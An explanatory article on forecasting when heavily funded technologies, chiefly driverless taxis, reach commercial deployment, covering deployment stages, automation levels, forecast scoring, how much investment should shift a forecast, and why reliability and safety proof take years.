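# Forecasting when heavily funded technologies reach commercial deployment

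## What counts as commercial deployment, and why would investment seem to predict it?

A deployment forecast is an estimate of when a new technology will move from development into ordinary paid use. Governments draft regulations and companies make plans based on these forecasts. People tend to predict launch dates confidently for heavily funded technologies, but many of those dates pass without a launch.

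Self-driving cars are the standard example. Car and technology companies spent an estimated $100 billion on them between 2010 and 2021, according to The Week. Several, including General Motors, Waymo, Toyota and Honda, had promised a product by 2020 (Piper, 2020, *It's 2020. Where are our self-driving cars?*). Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020, and by September 2026 it served 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Most of those cities got the service years later than the promises implied, and most of the world still does not have it. How wrong the forecasts were depends a good deal on which event the forecaster had in mind.

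### The stages of deployment

People use "deployment" to mean at least six different events, which can be many years apart. The table lists them, with example dates for a hypothetical robot that cleans hotel bathrooms.

| Stage | What has to be true | Year the invented robot gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The technology does the task at least once, under conditions its developer chose | 2012 |
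| Pilot | A limited group of real users tries it, usually with a subsidy or close supervision | 2014 |
| First paid service | Paying customers use it in ordinary conditions, without the developer's staff standing in for it | 2016 |
| Profitable service | What customers pay covers the cost of providing it | 2021 |
| Stated market share | It serves a named fraction of the market, here a tenth of hotel rooms | 2026 |
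| Near-universal use | Almost every hotel that could use it does | Not yet |

The accuracy of a forecast depends on what counts as deployment. Suppose that in 2010 somebody predicted that robots would be cleaning hotel bathrooms by 2016. The prediction was exactly right if it meant that some hotel would be paying for a robot that worked without an engineer standing by, but ten years off if it meant that robots would be cleaning the bathrooms in a tenth of hotel rooms. Forecasters call this gap between the forecast date and the actual date the slip.

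Commercial deployment begins with the first paid service. It doesn't require profit or scale, meaning the share of the relevant market that the technology serves. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there and far more than a demonstration would involve. But nearly half the miles its cars drove carried no passenger, and the number of rides doesn't show whether fares cover the cost of all that driving. Large-scale service is still a forecast. Movemnt's *Latest McKinsey report concludes autonomous technology is developing rapidly* describes a McKinsey survey in which driverless taxis were already running in their first American and Chinese cities, but the expected date for a global rollout at scale had moved from 2029 to 2030.

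The time between stages also varies by technology, so a forecaster can infer little about the date of commercial service from the date of a demonstration alone. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI by more than 100 experts, gives two contrasting cases. AI coding assistants were widely used by software developers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training.

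### Levels of driving automation and the operating domain

Forecasts about cars are also ambiguous because "self-driving" can mean different things. The usual solution is to use the scale in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an international engineering association. The scale sorts driving automation into six levels according to what the human still has to do.

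At Level 0 the person drives, and the car at most gives a warning or brakes for a moment in an emergency. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both, but the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, though a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4 the car needs no human driver, but only within set places and conditions. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a plain-language version from the US road safety regulator, sums up Level 4 as "system drives, you ride". A Level 5 car can drive itself wherever, and in whatever weather, a typically skilled human could reasonably drive.

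For a taxi business, the step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most. A Level 4 car that has a fault, or meets conditions it cannot handle, must bring itself to a safe stop without anyone responding to an alarm. The company needs the car to do this before it can stop paying someone to sit in the driver's seat.

The set places and conditions are the system's operating domain (SAE's full term is "operational design domain"). It can include geography, weather, time of day, speed and type of road. One of SAE's examples is a truck that carries parts from a fenced seaport to a warehouse 30 miles away, by a fixed route and only in daytime. A taxi that works across a whole city, at night and in the rain, may also be Level 4, but it is far harder to build. SAE notes that Level 4 vehicles have existed on enclosed courses for decades, as airport shuttles and people movers. A 2016 prediction that "Level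 4 vehicles will carry passengers by 2021" would therefore already have been true when it was made.

A forecaster therefore learns very little from a level without a domain. Much of a driverless service's growth consists of widening its domain while its level stays the same. For instance, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in late October 2026 Waymo was adding that coverage across five metropolitan areas within a week.

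The levels mislead forecasters in two other ways. First, a level describes what the manufacturer designed the system to do, because no set of tests can conclusively verify a level. A prototype with a safety driver at the wheel counts as Level 4 if that is the design, so a company can truthfully announce a Level 4 car that nobody can hire. Second, companies don't have to deploy the levels in numerical order, so a company can go straight to Level 4 and never sell a Level 3 car.

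In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises a car that is stuck, perhaps by sketching a path around unexpected roadworks or confirming through the cameras that an object in the lane is an empty bag. The car still does the driving, so SAE still classes it as automated. If the person steers and brakes, that is remote driving, which SAE does not count as automation. A paid service therefore qualifies as commercial deployment if its cars occasionally get remote assistance, but not if the company's staff routinely steer them from an office. It is less clear how much assistance would disqualify a service, so a careful forecaster has to specify the limit.

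### How forecasters state and score a date

"Driverless taxis by 2020" is a poor forecast, even if it is sincere, because readers can't tell how sure its author was or what would count as success.

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of a launch by 31 December 2020. Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether the forecast came true. For a taxi service, they might specify the size of the area, whether any member of the public can book, whether staff may sit in the car, and whose figures settle a dispute. Different criteria can lead to different verdicts. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an essay on how soon AI could do most human work, includes a table of past self-driving predictions and grades most of them overoptimistic. According to a note beneath the table, the grading assumes that some of the predictions meant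 "widespread" or "available for sale". Without that assumption, test programmes and pilot taxi schemes might make some of them true.

Forecasters often report a median. When one person forecasts a date, the median is the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. A median of 2030 therefore leaves a 50% chance that the event happens later, possibly much later. Two people can share that median even if one thinks 2045 or later is nearly impossible and the other gives it a 25% chance. For a group, the median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, so one extreme guess has little effect on it. Bengio and colleagues report a pilot study in which participants estimated how likely AI progress was to speed up enough to fit six years' worth into two. The median answer was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who have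 a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments.

The measurement usually relies on the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Take the forecast probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, square the result, and average over all the questions. Lower is better. Suppose two people forecast a launch by 2020 and no launch comes:

- Ann had said 90%, so her score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.
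- Ben had said 30%, so his score is (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09.

If the launch had come on time, Ann would have scored 0.01 and Ben 0.49. A useful baseline is 0.25, the score of someone who answers 50% to every question. (Some tournaments add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles all these figures.) Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but announces *p*, the score to expect is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Ben may have been lucky on this one question, and it takes a long run of questions to tell.

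### The inference from investment to deployment

People sometimes infer from heavy investment that deployment is near. Lib Dem Voice's *Are we really heading for driverless cars?*, a post on a British party blog, said that Google alone was spending billions of dollars on the problem and called this a "pragmatic reason to be optimistic", although it allowed that the cars might come a few years after 2020 and not on all roads. *Gauging investment in self-driving cars*, a more careful 2017 document from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, counted nearly $80 billion in announced deals over three years. It also reported a consensus that wide deployment would come in "years rather than decades". Brookings did not base that forecast on the investment figures, but a reader could easily do so.

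Investment would seem to predict deployment because investors have access to information that outsiders lack. Before committing, a large investor can ask to see test logs, failure rates, cost estimates and the engineers' own schedules, most of which the company never publishes. Investors also lose money when they judge badly, so they have a stronger incentive than most commentators to get the answer right. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* states the unqualified premise that no one is better placed to predict the success of self-driving than the companies and their investors.

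Money also directly improves the odds of deployment by paying for engineers, sensors, computing and fleets of test cars. If the many remaining problems can each be solved with enough effort, a bigger budget should solve them sooner. The case also doesn't rest on one company's judgement. Brookings counted more than 160 deals, which involved competing carmakers, chip firms and start-ups. Any one backer may be wrong, but only one of these rivals has to succeed for the technology to arrive.

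This argument combines two claims: that investment is a sign of an early launch, because investors know something about the project, and that investment causes an early launch, because the money speeds up the work. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, investors could be well informed about a project that more money won't speed up, or their money could rescue a project they know little about.

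How strongly investment predicts deployment depends on how often money also goes to technologies that do not arrive. In an invented example, 20 of 100 ambitious technologies reached paid service within five years. Heavy investment had gone to 16 of those 20 and to 32 of the other 80, so 16 of the 48 heavily funded technologies, or one in three, arrived on time. Knowing that a technology was heavily funded would raise its estimated chance of launching within five years from 20% to 33%, but a launch would still be unlikely. If only 8 of the other 80 had drawn heavy investment, the chance would be 16 in 24, or two in three. A list of well-funded successes, however long, therefore cannot establish that investment predicts deployment. One also needs the well-funded failures and some idea of how technologies without much money fared.

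Accurate predictions of launch dates by investors and companies would also support the claim, particularly if they were more accurate than those of outsiders who can't see the test logs. If outsiders did as well or better, the private information would be less useful than it seems. The causal claim needs different evidence. It would be supported if expected launch dates moved earlier after a surge of funding, compared with those of similar projects that had no surge. If spending doubled and the expected date kept getting later, that would count against it.

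McKinsey's *The road ahead for mobility investment* (2025) puts disclosed investment in autonomous driving since 2010 at $231 billion, and suggests that the total may be large because the technology has moved from pilots to deployment, which costs more. If so, deployment is driving some of the investment, and a total compiled afterwards can't show that investment predicted deployment. A fair test would use only the investment known when the forecast was made. It would also have to define investment, because Brookings included acquisitions, and the price of an acquisition goes to the company's former owners rather than directly to development.

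Anyone who expects an early launch because investors have put money in should also expect a later one when they pull out. By 2023 several companies had abandoned self-driving, and *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* treated their departure as a bad sign for the technology, on the same premise that investors know best. What happened after those withdrawals is therefore also evidence about whether investment predicts deployment.

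## Why can billions of dollars fail to bring a launch date closer?

A bigger budget brings a launch forward only if more people or equipment can finish the remaining work sooner. A company that needs two factories can build both at once. But its engineers cannot repair a fault before somebody has found it, and the next fault may not show up until they have repaired the first.

### Work that money can and cannot speed up

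*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011), a review of research on scheduling development projects, describes three main ways developers can spend money to finish sooner. They can put more people on the work, although each addition helps less than the one before. They can start one step before the previous one has finished, as vaccine makers did in 2020 when they began production before their trials were over. They can also pursue several approaches at once, in case some fail. The American atomic bomb programme initially supported five methods of producing fissionable material, at an expected cost of about $100 million each. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941 but proved intractable, and by November 1942 the authorities had cancelled the centrifuge plant and still had other methods to fall back on.

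Some work takes a fixed amount of time or has to happen in order. A safety trial that follows each patient for two years takes at least two years, even if the company recruits all the patients in a week. Permit applications wait in a queue at the regulator. Some faults appear only after customers have used the product through a winter. Engineers also tend to work in rounds, testing a design, finding what is wrong and changing it before they test again. A larger fleet of test cars can make each test quicker, but engineers can't start the fifth round until they know the result of the fourth.

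A simple formula separates the two kinds of work:

T = S + W/k

T is the time until launch. S is the number of years of serial work, which has to happen in sequence or in calendar time. W is the number of years that the remaining, divisible work would take with the present resources, and k is the factor by which those resources increase. (Computer scientists use the same reasoning, under the name of Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program will run on more processors.)

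Suppose a project has six years of work that money can't shorten (S = 6) and four years of work that speeds up in proportion to the budget (W = 4). On its present budget, it would take ten years. Quadrupling the budget would reduce that to 6 + 4/4 = 7 years, whereas if all the work were divisible, it would take two and a half. The first doubling of the budget saves two years, the second saves one, and the third saves only six months. Even with a hundred times the budget, the launch would be slightly more than six years away.

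In practice nobody knows S at the start, because part of the serial work is discovering what the problems are. If the engineers in this example find three more years of serial work, the launch will be 9 + 1 = 10 years away, as the company expected before it quadrupled its spending.

The formula assumes that four times the resources finish the divisible work four times as fast, which is optimistic. New software engineers, for instance, have to learn the project from colleagues who stop their own work to teach them, so hiring can delay a late project further. The formula also treats the serial part, S, as fixed, but trying several designs at once can shorten it on average.

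Scherer illustrates this second point with an example that the economist Richard Nelson published in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter aircraft, and it takes 20 months to build and test a prototype. There is a 40% chance that the design turns out well and needs another 20 months of development, and a 60% chance that it turns out badly and needs another 50. With one prototype, the expected time is 20 + (0.4 × 20) + (0.6 × 50) = 58 months. With two different prototypes built side by side, the chance that both turn out badly is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and the expected time falls to 50.8 months. Two prototypes also have a slightly lower expected cost, $88 million instead of $90 million, because bad designs are so expensive to finish. But even a hundred prototypes would not bring the total below 40 months, because the air force would still need 20 months to build and test a design and 20 more to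 develop it.

Hurried work can also produce less. If a company doubles its research spending but keeps it up for only half as long, it spends the same total but gains less know-how. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, call this effect "time compression diseconomies". They compare it to a business student who learns less in a one-year course than in a two-year course, even when every input except time is doubled. A company also needs some things it cannot buy, such as its customers' trust, which it has to earn through a record of honest dealing.

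British fertility clinics provide some evidence for this. *The origins of time compression diseconomies* (Srikanth, Anand and Stan, 2021) found that clinics that accumulated experience faster had lower success rates, and that the effect was worse at clinics that mainly treated complex cases. Fast-growing clinics may differ from slower ones in other ways, but the result is what one would expect if staff need time to learn from one group of patients before they treat the next.

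Extra money can even delay a product by making the project bigger. In *Dynamics of Crowdfunding*, Mollick (2014) checked design and technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays in advance for proposed products. All had raised their target sum and promised delivery before July 2012. Only about a quarter delivered on time, and a third had yet to deliver. Projects that raised ten times their target were half as likely to have delivered by a given time as those that just reached it, even after Mollick allowed for the size of the target. Founders of the most heavily funded projects blamed manufacturing, shipping, certification and changes of scale and scope. Unlike venture capital, most Kickstarter money comes with an order to fill, but a company that responds to a large investment by planning a more ambitious product will run into the same trouble.

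### Why investors pay for projects that will probably fail

An investor can know all this and still be right to invest. Suppose a $1 million stake in a company has a 10% chance of returning $20 million and a 90% chance of returning nothing. The stake will probably lose everything, but it is worth buying because it returns $2 million on average. It would break even at a 5% chance of success, so an outsider who sees somebody buy it and knows the possible payoff can infer only that the buyer thinks the chance of success is above 5%.

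Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, make many such bets at once. *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016) describes a typical fund as backing ten to twenty start-ups, expecting 80% to 90% of its early investments to fail, and looking for companies that could pay back ten to a hundred times the stake. With twenty independent bets like the one above, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. The fund's managers can therefore be fairly confident of having a winner even though they expect each particular company to fail.

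Investors can also be wrong about dates and still do well. A 10% chance of a hundredfold payoff is worth ten times the stake on average. If the payoff took fifteen years to arrive instead of the promised five, that average would still amount to a return of about 17% a year. The delay would greatly reduce the investor's return without making the investment a mistake, but a forecast that relied on the promised date would be ten years off.

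Early investors don't always need the product to succeed, either. They get their money back when another company buys the start-up or it sells shares to the public, and both can happen before the technology is proven. Gaddy and colleagues mention several biofuel companies that went public, returned money to their early backers and then fell short of the market's expectations. One of them, Kior, sold shares in 2011 and filed for bankruptcy in 2014.

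Established companies also spend to protect the business they already have. A taxi company worth $30 billion might see a 10% chance of driverless cars arriving within the decade, and expect to lose everything if they arrive and it has none. If a $2 billion research programme would prevent that loss, it would save an expected $3 billion and be worth paying for, even though the company thinks the cars probably won't arrive in that time. Five such companies would together spend $10 billion on a technology that each thinks has a 10% chance of arriving within the decade.

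That total would also exaggerate how much faster the work was going. Rivals keep their results secret, so each spends money discovering many of the same faults. Five companies with $2 billion each are more like the air force's parallel prototypes than like one company with k = 5. Having several teams improves the chance that at least one design turns out well, but each team still has to go through its own sequence of steps.

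### How much funding should change a forecast

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the adjustment. The forecaster needs a starting probability, or prior, and an idea of how often the evidence appears both when the event happens and when it doesn't. As an illustration, take a technology with a 20% chance of reaching paid service within five years. Suppose that large investment goes to 90% of the technologies that succeed and to 60% of those that fail. On learning that investors have put in a large sum, the forecaster should move to

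(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%.

Heavy funding is only weak evidence of success, because most of the failures had it too. Its absence is stronger evidence in this example. Only 10% of the successes lacked large investment, compared with 40% of the failures, so a technology without it would have about a 6% chance of success. A withdrawal of funds is harder to interpret, because owners may leave when they expect a rival to win. The closures of the self-driving companies Argo AI and Cruise, for example, do not necessarily mean that the technology is failing.

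Forecasters can easily count the same evidence several times. In the example, funding is 1.5 times as common among successes as among failures. If five investors had each studied the technology independently, a forecaster could multiply the odds of success by 1.5 five times and get a probability of about 65%. But later investors often put money in because earlier ones did, or because they all saw the same demonstration. If the other four just followed the first, the probability should stay near 27%. The 160 or more deals that Brookings counted in self-driving cars were therefore much weaker evidence than 160 independent opinions would have been.

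Many people would give spending far more weight, because they regard it as an implicit forecast by well-informed firms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, sets out this view and cites the more than $300 billion a year that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing in AI infrastructure. Spending in the previous large AI boom, in the 1980s, was far smaller. Its most ambitious project, a database of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade.

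Sarma and colleagues also caution that the companies that spend the most are often the ones that announce the earliest dates, so the spending doesn't independently confirm the announcements. These companies may be spending mainly because it would be disastrous if a competitor got there first. A few very rich companies that lack equally attractive uses for their money might also invest this much without being very confident about timing.

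It can also be unclear which event the spending is a sign of. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) argues that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and changes in the economy move at very different speeds, and that people go wrong by assuming one speed for all of them. A large research budget may show that a company expects a breakthrough, but not when it expects customers.

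What a company spends money on is usually more informative than how much it spends. The forecast implied by the spending deserves the most weight when the money would be wasted if the launch came late. Leasing depots and hiring cleaners for a driverless fleet is therefore stronger evidence of a launch next spring than opening a research laboratory, which could be worthwhile even if the launch were years away. The forecast also deserves more weight if the firm is spending its own money, has seen test results that outsiders haven't, and could easily have invested in something else. If several such firms reached the same decision from different evidence, a forecaster would have good reason to move well beyond 27%.

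### Why raising money encourages early dates

Founders raising money have a reason to name an early launch date, because investors will usually pay more for a company that expects to have customers in three years than for one that expects them in seven. But founders can also name too early a date in good faith. A founder who believes that all the work is divisible will tell investors that four times the money turns ten years into two and a half. With S = 6 and W = 4, the work would take seven years, so that promise is four and a half years too early.

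The way investors choose among companies makes this worse. Suppose five honest founders are working on the same product, which will take six years, and they estimate four, five, six, seven and eight years. Their estimates average six years, but if investors back the founder who said four, the public hears only that estimate, which is two years too early.

The best evidence on what companies say while raising money comes from mergers with special purpose acquisition companies, or SPACs. A SPAC raises money on the stock market before it has any business, then takes a private company public by merging with it. American companies that go public in the ordinary way seldom publish detailed forecasts, because the law gives them little protection if investors sue over a wrong one. Companies that merged with SPACs relied on stronger protection until the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets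 regulator, tightened the rules in January 2024.

Both sides of a SPAC merger gain from optimistic projections. *Should SPAC Forecasts be Sacked?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) explains that the SPAC's sponsors get paid only if the deal goes through, and that the private company can get a higher price by making more aggressive projections.

Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections*, collected forecasts from twenty years of SPAC mergers. Four in five mergers came with at least one financial projection, and the average projection reached nearly four years ahead. Companies met only 35% of the revenue forecasts whose date had already passed, and they did worse on the longer-range ones. They projected average revenue growth of 116% a year, while companies that had recently gone public in the ordinary way had achieved 41%.

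Companies that merged with SPACs changed their forecasts after raising the money, which suggests that fundraising itself encouraged the long forecasts. In the year after the merger, only 38% of the companies gave any guidance about future results, and that guidance extended an average of 0.61 years ahead, or about seven months. If SPACs had simply attracted companies with unusually optimistic managers, those managers would presumably have kept forecasting four years ahead. However, these were forecasts of revenue rather than launch dates, and a company can miss a revenue target with a product that launched on time but sold badly.

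Launch dates are part of the sales pitch to investors. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers* (2026), the business professor Yuchi Yao analyses 709 investor calls about SPAC mergers and finds that about 12% of the sentences concern the future. Most of these are specific, with timelines, milestones and plans for production capacity. In 2021, for example, the electric car maker Polestar gave launch years for three future models, and two of those years proved too early.

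Detailed timelines give expert investors something to question, and Yao doesn't conclude that companies should withhold them. A simulation in the same research suggests that the 2024 rule, by making it harder to raise money, costs private companies more than it saves inexperienced investors. Forecasters can also use the timelines as lists of assumptions to check. The launch date itself is likely to be optimistic, particularly if the company announced it while raising money.

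### The clean-energy investments of 2006 to 2011

Investors can also give up before a technology is ready. A venture capital fund usually lasts ten years and spends about five buying stakes and five selling them. If it cannot sell its stake in a company within three to five years of a large funding round, it will probably write the company off. A company that needs six years to complete steps that must be done one after another cannot launch within that time, however much the fund invests.

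Many clean-energy companies were in this position. Venture capital firms put more than $25 billion into them between 2006 and 2011 and lost over half of it, according to an MIT Energy Initiative study by Gaddy and colleagues. The case for investing had looked strong because fuel prices were rising, governments were offering generous subsidies, and several solar companies had already gone public at high valuations. John Doerr, a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, said in 2007 that green technology was "bigger than the Internet".

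The study compared clean-energy, software and medical companies that raised their first main round of venture capital in those six years. Investors had put similar sums into all three groups at similar points in a company's life, but average returns were much lower in clean energy. More than 90% of the clean-energy companies funded after 2007 returned less to their first-round investors than those investors had put in. Returns also varied greatly with the type of clean-energy company.

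| Type of clean-energy company | Returned to first-round investors per dollar invested |
|---|---|
| Software, such as programs that analyse energy use | About $3.50 |
| Finance for building projects with proven technology | About 25 cents |
| Other services, such as efficiency consulting and waste processing | About 20 cents |
| New materials, chemicals and processes | About 17 cents |
| New combinations of existing hardware | About 5 cents |

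The companies developing new materials and processes lost the most money in total, more than $600 million for their first-round investors. Gaddy and colleagues say these companies were a poor fit for venture capital because problems with new science take a long time to fix. Many also had to raise hundreds of millions of dollars for factories while they were still developing the basic technology. They then had to compete with cheap conventional solar panels or abundant oil and gas in markets with thin profit margins. Large energy companies showed little interest in acquiring these businesses.

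Medical start-ups also depend on slow and expensive science, but they did better than clean-energy start-ups. The study suggests that this is partly because large drug companies buy start-ups whose drugs have passed important tests but do not yet have approval. The venture fund gets its money back, and the drug company, which can afford to wait, pays for the remaining years. The acquisition rates are not very far apart, though. Buyers acquired 6% of the medical start-ups, and acquired fewer than 4% of the clean-energy ones on good terms. Clean energy's few winners also did well, with the ten best investments together returning 8.6 times their cost, compared with 4.2 times for the ten best in medicine and 11.6 times in software.

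Two of the groups in the table lost most of their investors' money without depending on scientific advances, so slow science can't be the whole explanation. The finance companies used proven technology, and the hardware companies combined parts that already existed. Better Place, one of the hardware companies, raised nearly $1 billion for electric cars and a charging network before it went bankrupt. The 2008 financial crisis, falling gas prices and a glut of Chinese solar panels hurt many of these businesses, but Gaddy and colleagues think most would have failed anyway.

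The study measures what investors earned, not whether the technology reached the market. About 90% of the companies in the data had not closed, been acquired or gone public. The researchers counted such a company as a total loss if it had gone three years without new funding. That is reasonable for a venture fund, but a company that was slowly getting its product ready would count as a failure. Solar power also kept spreading while start-ups such as Solyndra and Nanosolar went under. They had bet on new kinds of panel and lost to makers of ordinary silicon panels, who could produce them on a much larger scale. A forecast that solar power would become cheap could easily have been right even if a forecast that a particular solar company would succeed was wrong.

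Gaddy and colleagues recommend finding investors who can wait much longer for a return, such as pension funds and wealthy individuals. These investors would not shorten the serial work, but they could keep a company in business until it finished. Anyone who forecasts that a particular company will launch in eight years should therefore check how it expects to fund itself until then.

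## Why does it take so long to get from a working demonstration to a reliable service?

Self-driving cars worked in demonstrations decades before anyone could hire one. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who later led Tesla's self-driving work, rode around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car, and it drove perfectly. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), that he had thought the product was very close. Waymo launched to the public in Phoenix about six years after that ride.

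### Nines of reliability

Karpathy, who was at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, explains the delay as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, so each added nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. In Karpathy's experience every nine takes the same amount of work, and a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first. In his five years at Tesla, the team got through two or three nines, and he thinks there are more to go.

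Suppose that each nine takes two years and that customers will accept one failure in 100,000 trips.

| Years of work | Success rate | Failures per 100,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 10,000 |
| 4 | 99% | 1,000 |
| 6 | 99.9% | 100 |
| 8 | 99.99% | 10 |
| 10 | 99.999% | 1 |

After two years the work is one-fifth done, but an observer who sees nine trips in ten succeed may think it is nine-tenths done. Later, the project seems to have stalled because the success rate rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point in years seven and eight, compared with nine points in years three and four, even though the engineers are working as productively as before. To avoid these mistakes, a forecaster can track the failure rate and how long each tenfold cut took.

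The number of nines a product needs depends on how serious a failure is. Karpathy says the gap between demonstration and product is especially wide where failures are too serious to tolerate, as in driving. American drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so they drive 99.9998% of miles without one, which is between five and six nines. Their success rate is nearly eight nines if only deaths count as failures.

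Errors also compound over a long task. If a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a single failure ruins the result, the chance of finishing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step the chance is about 90%, and at 99.99% it is about 99%. At two years per nine, improving each step from 99% to 99.99% takes another four years.

This calculation assumes that the steps fail independently and that mistakes can't be corrected. But a car that misses a turning can usually go round the block. If a system corrects nine in ten of its errors, its effective success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and its chance of finishing rises from 37% to 90%. Failures may also cluster on a few difficult routes, in which case more than 37% of trips succeed and the company can leave those routes out of its operating domain.

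Karpathy's equal-effort rule is an engineer's impression, and nobody has shown that it holds in general. It would be false if one improvement, such as a better sensor, removed most of the remaining failures at once, or if each round of failures were harder to find or repair than the one before. If the first nine took two years, the rule implies that the next four will take eight. They would take about 24 years if each nine took 50% longer than the one before, and just over three if each took a third less time.

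### Rare situations

Engineers usually fix the most common failures first, because those are the ones they see. That leaves a long list of rare events. For instance, a Waymo with passengers drove over a lit firework in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some of these events happen only once the service is running. Karpathy mentions people putting traffic cones on Waymo's cars, which people wouldn't do to an ordinary taxi.

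A hypothetical example shows why the list takes so long to work through. Suppose a car mishandles 20 kinds of event that each happen once in a million miles, another 20 that each happen once in 10 million, another 20 that each happen once in 100 million, and so on. It fails about 22 times per million miles. Fixing the 20 most common faults reduces that to 2.2, and fixing the next 20 reduces it to 0.22. Each additional nine of reliability takes another 20 fixes, which matches Karpathy's rule.

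But each group of faults takes longer to find than the last. For a 95% chance of meeting a particular event at least once, the cars must drive about 3 million miles if it belongs to the commonest group, 30 million if it belongs to the next, and 300 million if it belongs to the third. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour covers about 22 million miles a year. It would need seven weeks, then 16 months, then nearly 14 years. The repair work per nine stays the same while the searching grows tenfold. (If all the remaining events were about equally rare, each nine would take roughly the same number of test miles, so a lot depends on how widely their frequencies vary.)

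Money helps with the search. A fleet of 1,000 cars would cover the same distance in a tenth of the time, and engineers can rehearse millions of situations in simulation. However, a simulation contains only the kinds of event that somebody thought to include or that the software can generate. Engineers also have to test their fixes on the road, because a change that makes a car more cautious around fireworks might make it stop for a blowing leaf.

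### The cost of proving that a car is safe

Even a car with no faults left would need a great deal of driving to prove it. Let F be the chance of a failure in any one mile. If the miles are independent, the chance of driving N miles without a failure is (1 − F)ᴺ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below F, the testers need a run so long that a car with that failure rate would have no more than a 5% chance of completing it:

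(1 − F)ᴺ = 0.05, so N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is very close to −3 and, when F is small, ln(1 − F) is very close to −F. It also means that N miles without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) applies the same reasoning to automated driving, giving the factor as 2.99 and considering values up to 9.21, which corresponds to 99.99% confidence.

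By the same rule, a hundred faultless rides show that fewer than about 3% of rides go wrong. The approximation is inaccurate for a single ride, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95% on the failure rate. Karpathy's perfect trip around Palo Alto was therefore strong evidence only that the car failed on no more than 95% of its trips.

The best-known application to cars is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

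| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row is based on an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For deaths, the same 100 cars would need to drive for about 500 years. Improvements are much easier to detect when they are larger or when the events are more common, so a company can draw useful conclusions about injuries long before it can draw any about deaths.

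The 275 million miles is a minimum, since by the same reasoning one death during the test would raise it to about 435 million. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) calculates how many extra miles a fleet needs after a death, and how the requirement changes if assessors already have some confidence in the engineering. The requirement also changes with the human death rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022, and showing that a fleet matches it would take only about 224 million miles.

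People may also demand that self-driving cars be much safer than human drivers. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) assumed that society would want a death rate a thousand times lower, and estimated that proving a car met that standard would take roughly thirty billion miles of driving. It called attempts to guarantee safety by accumulating mileage "naive at best" and argued for a formal model of safe driving instead.

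All these figures hold only if the car stays the same throughout the test and the test roads resemble the roads where it will operate. Strictly, the count should restart after every major software update. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before release. They recommended other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies, and warned that some uncertainty would remain even with these.

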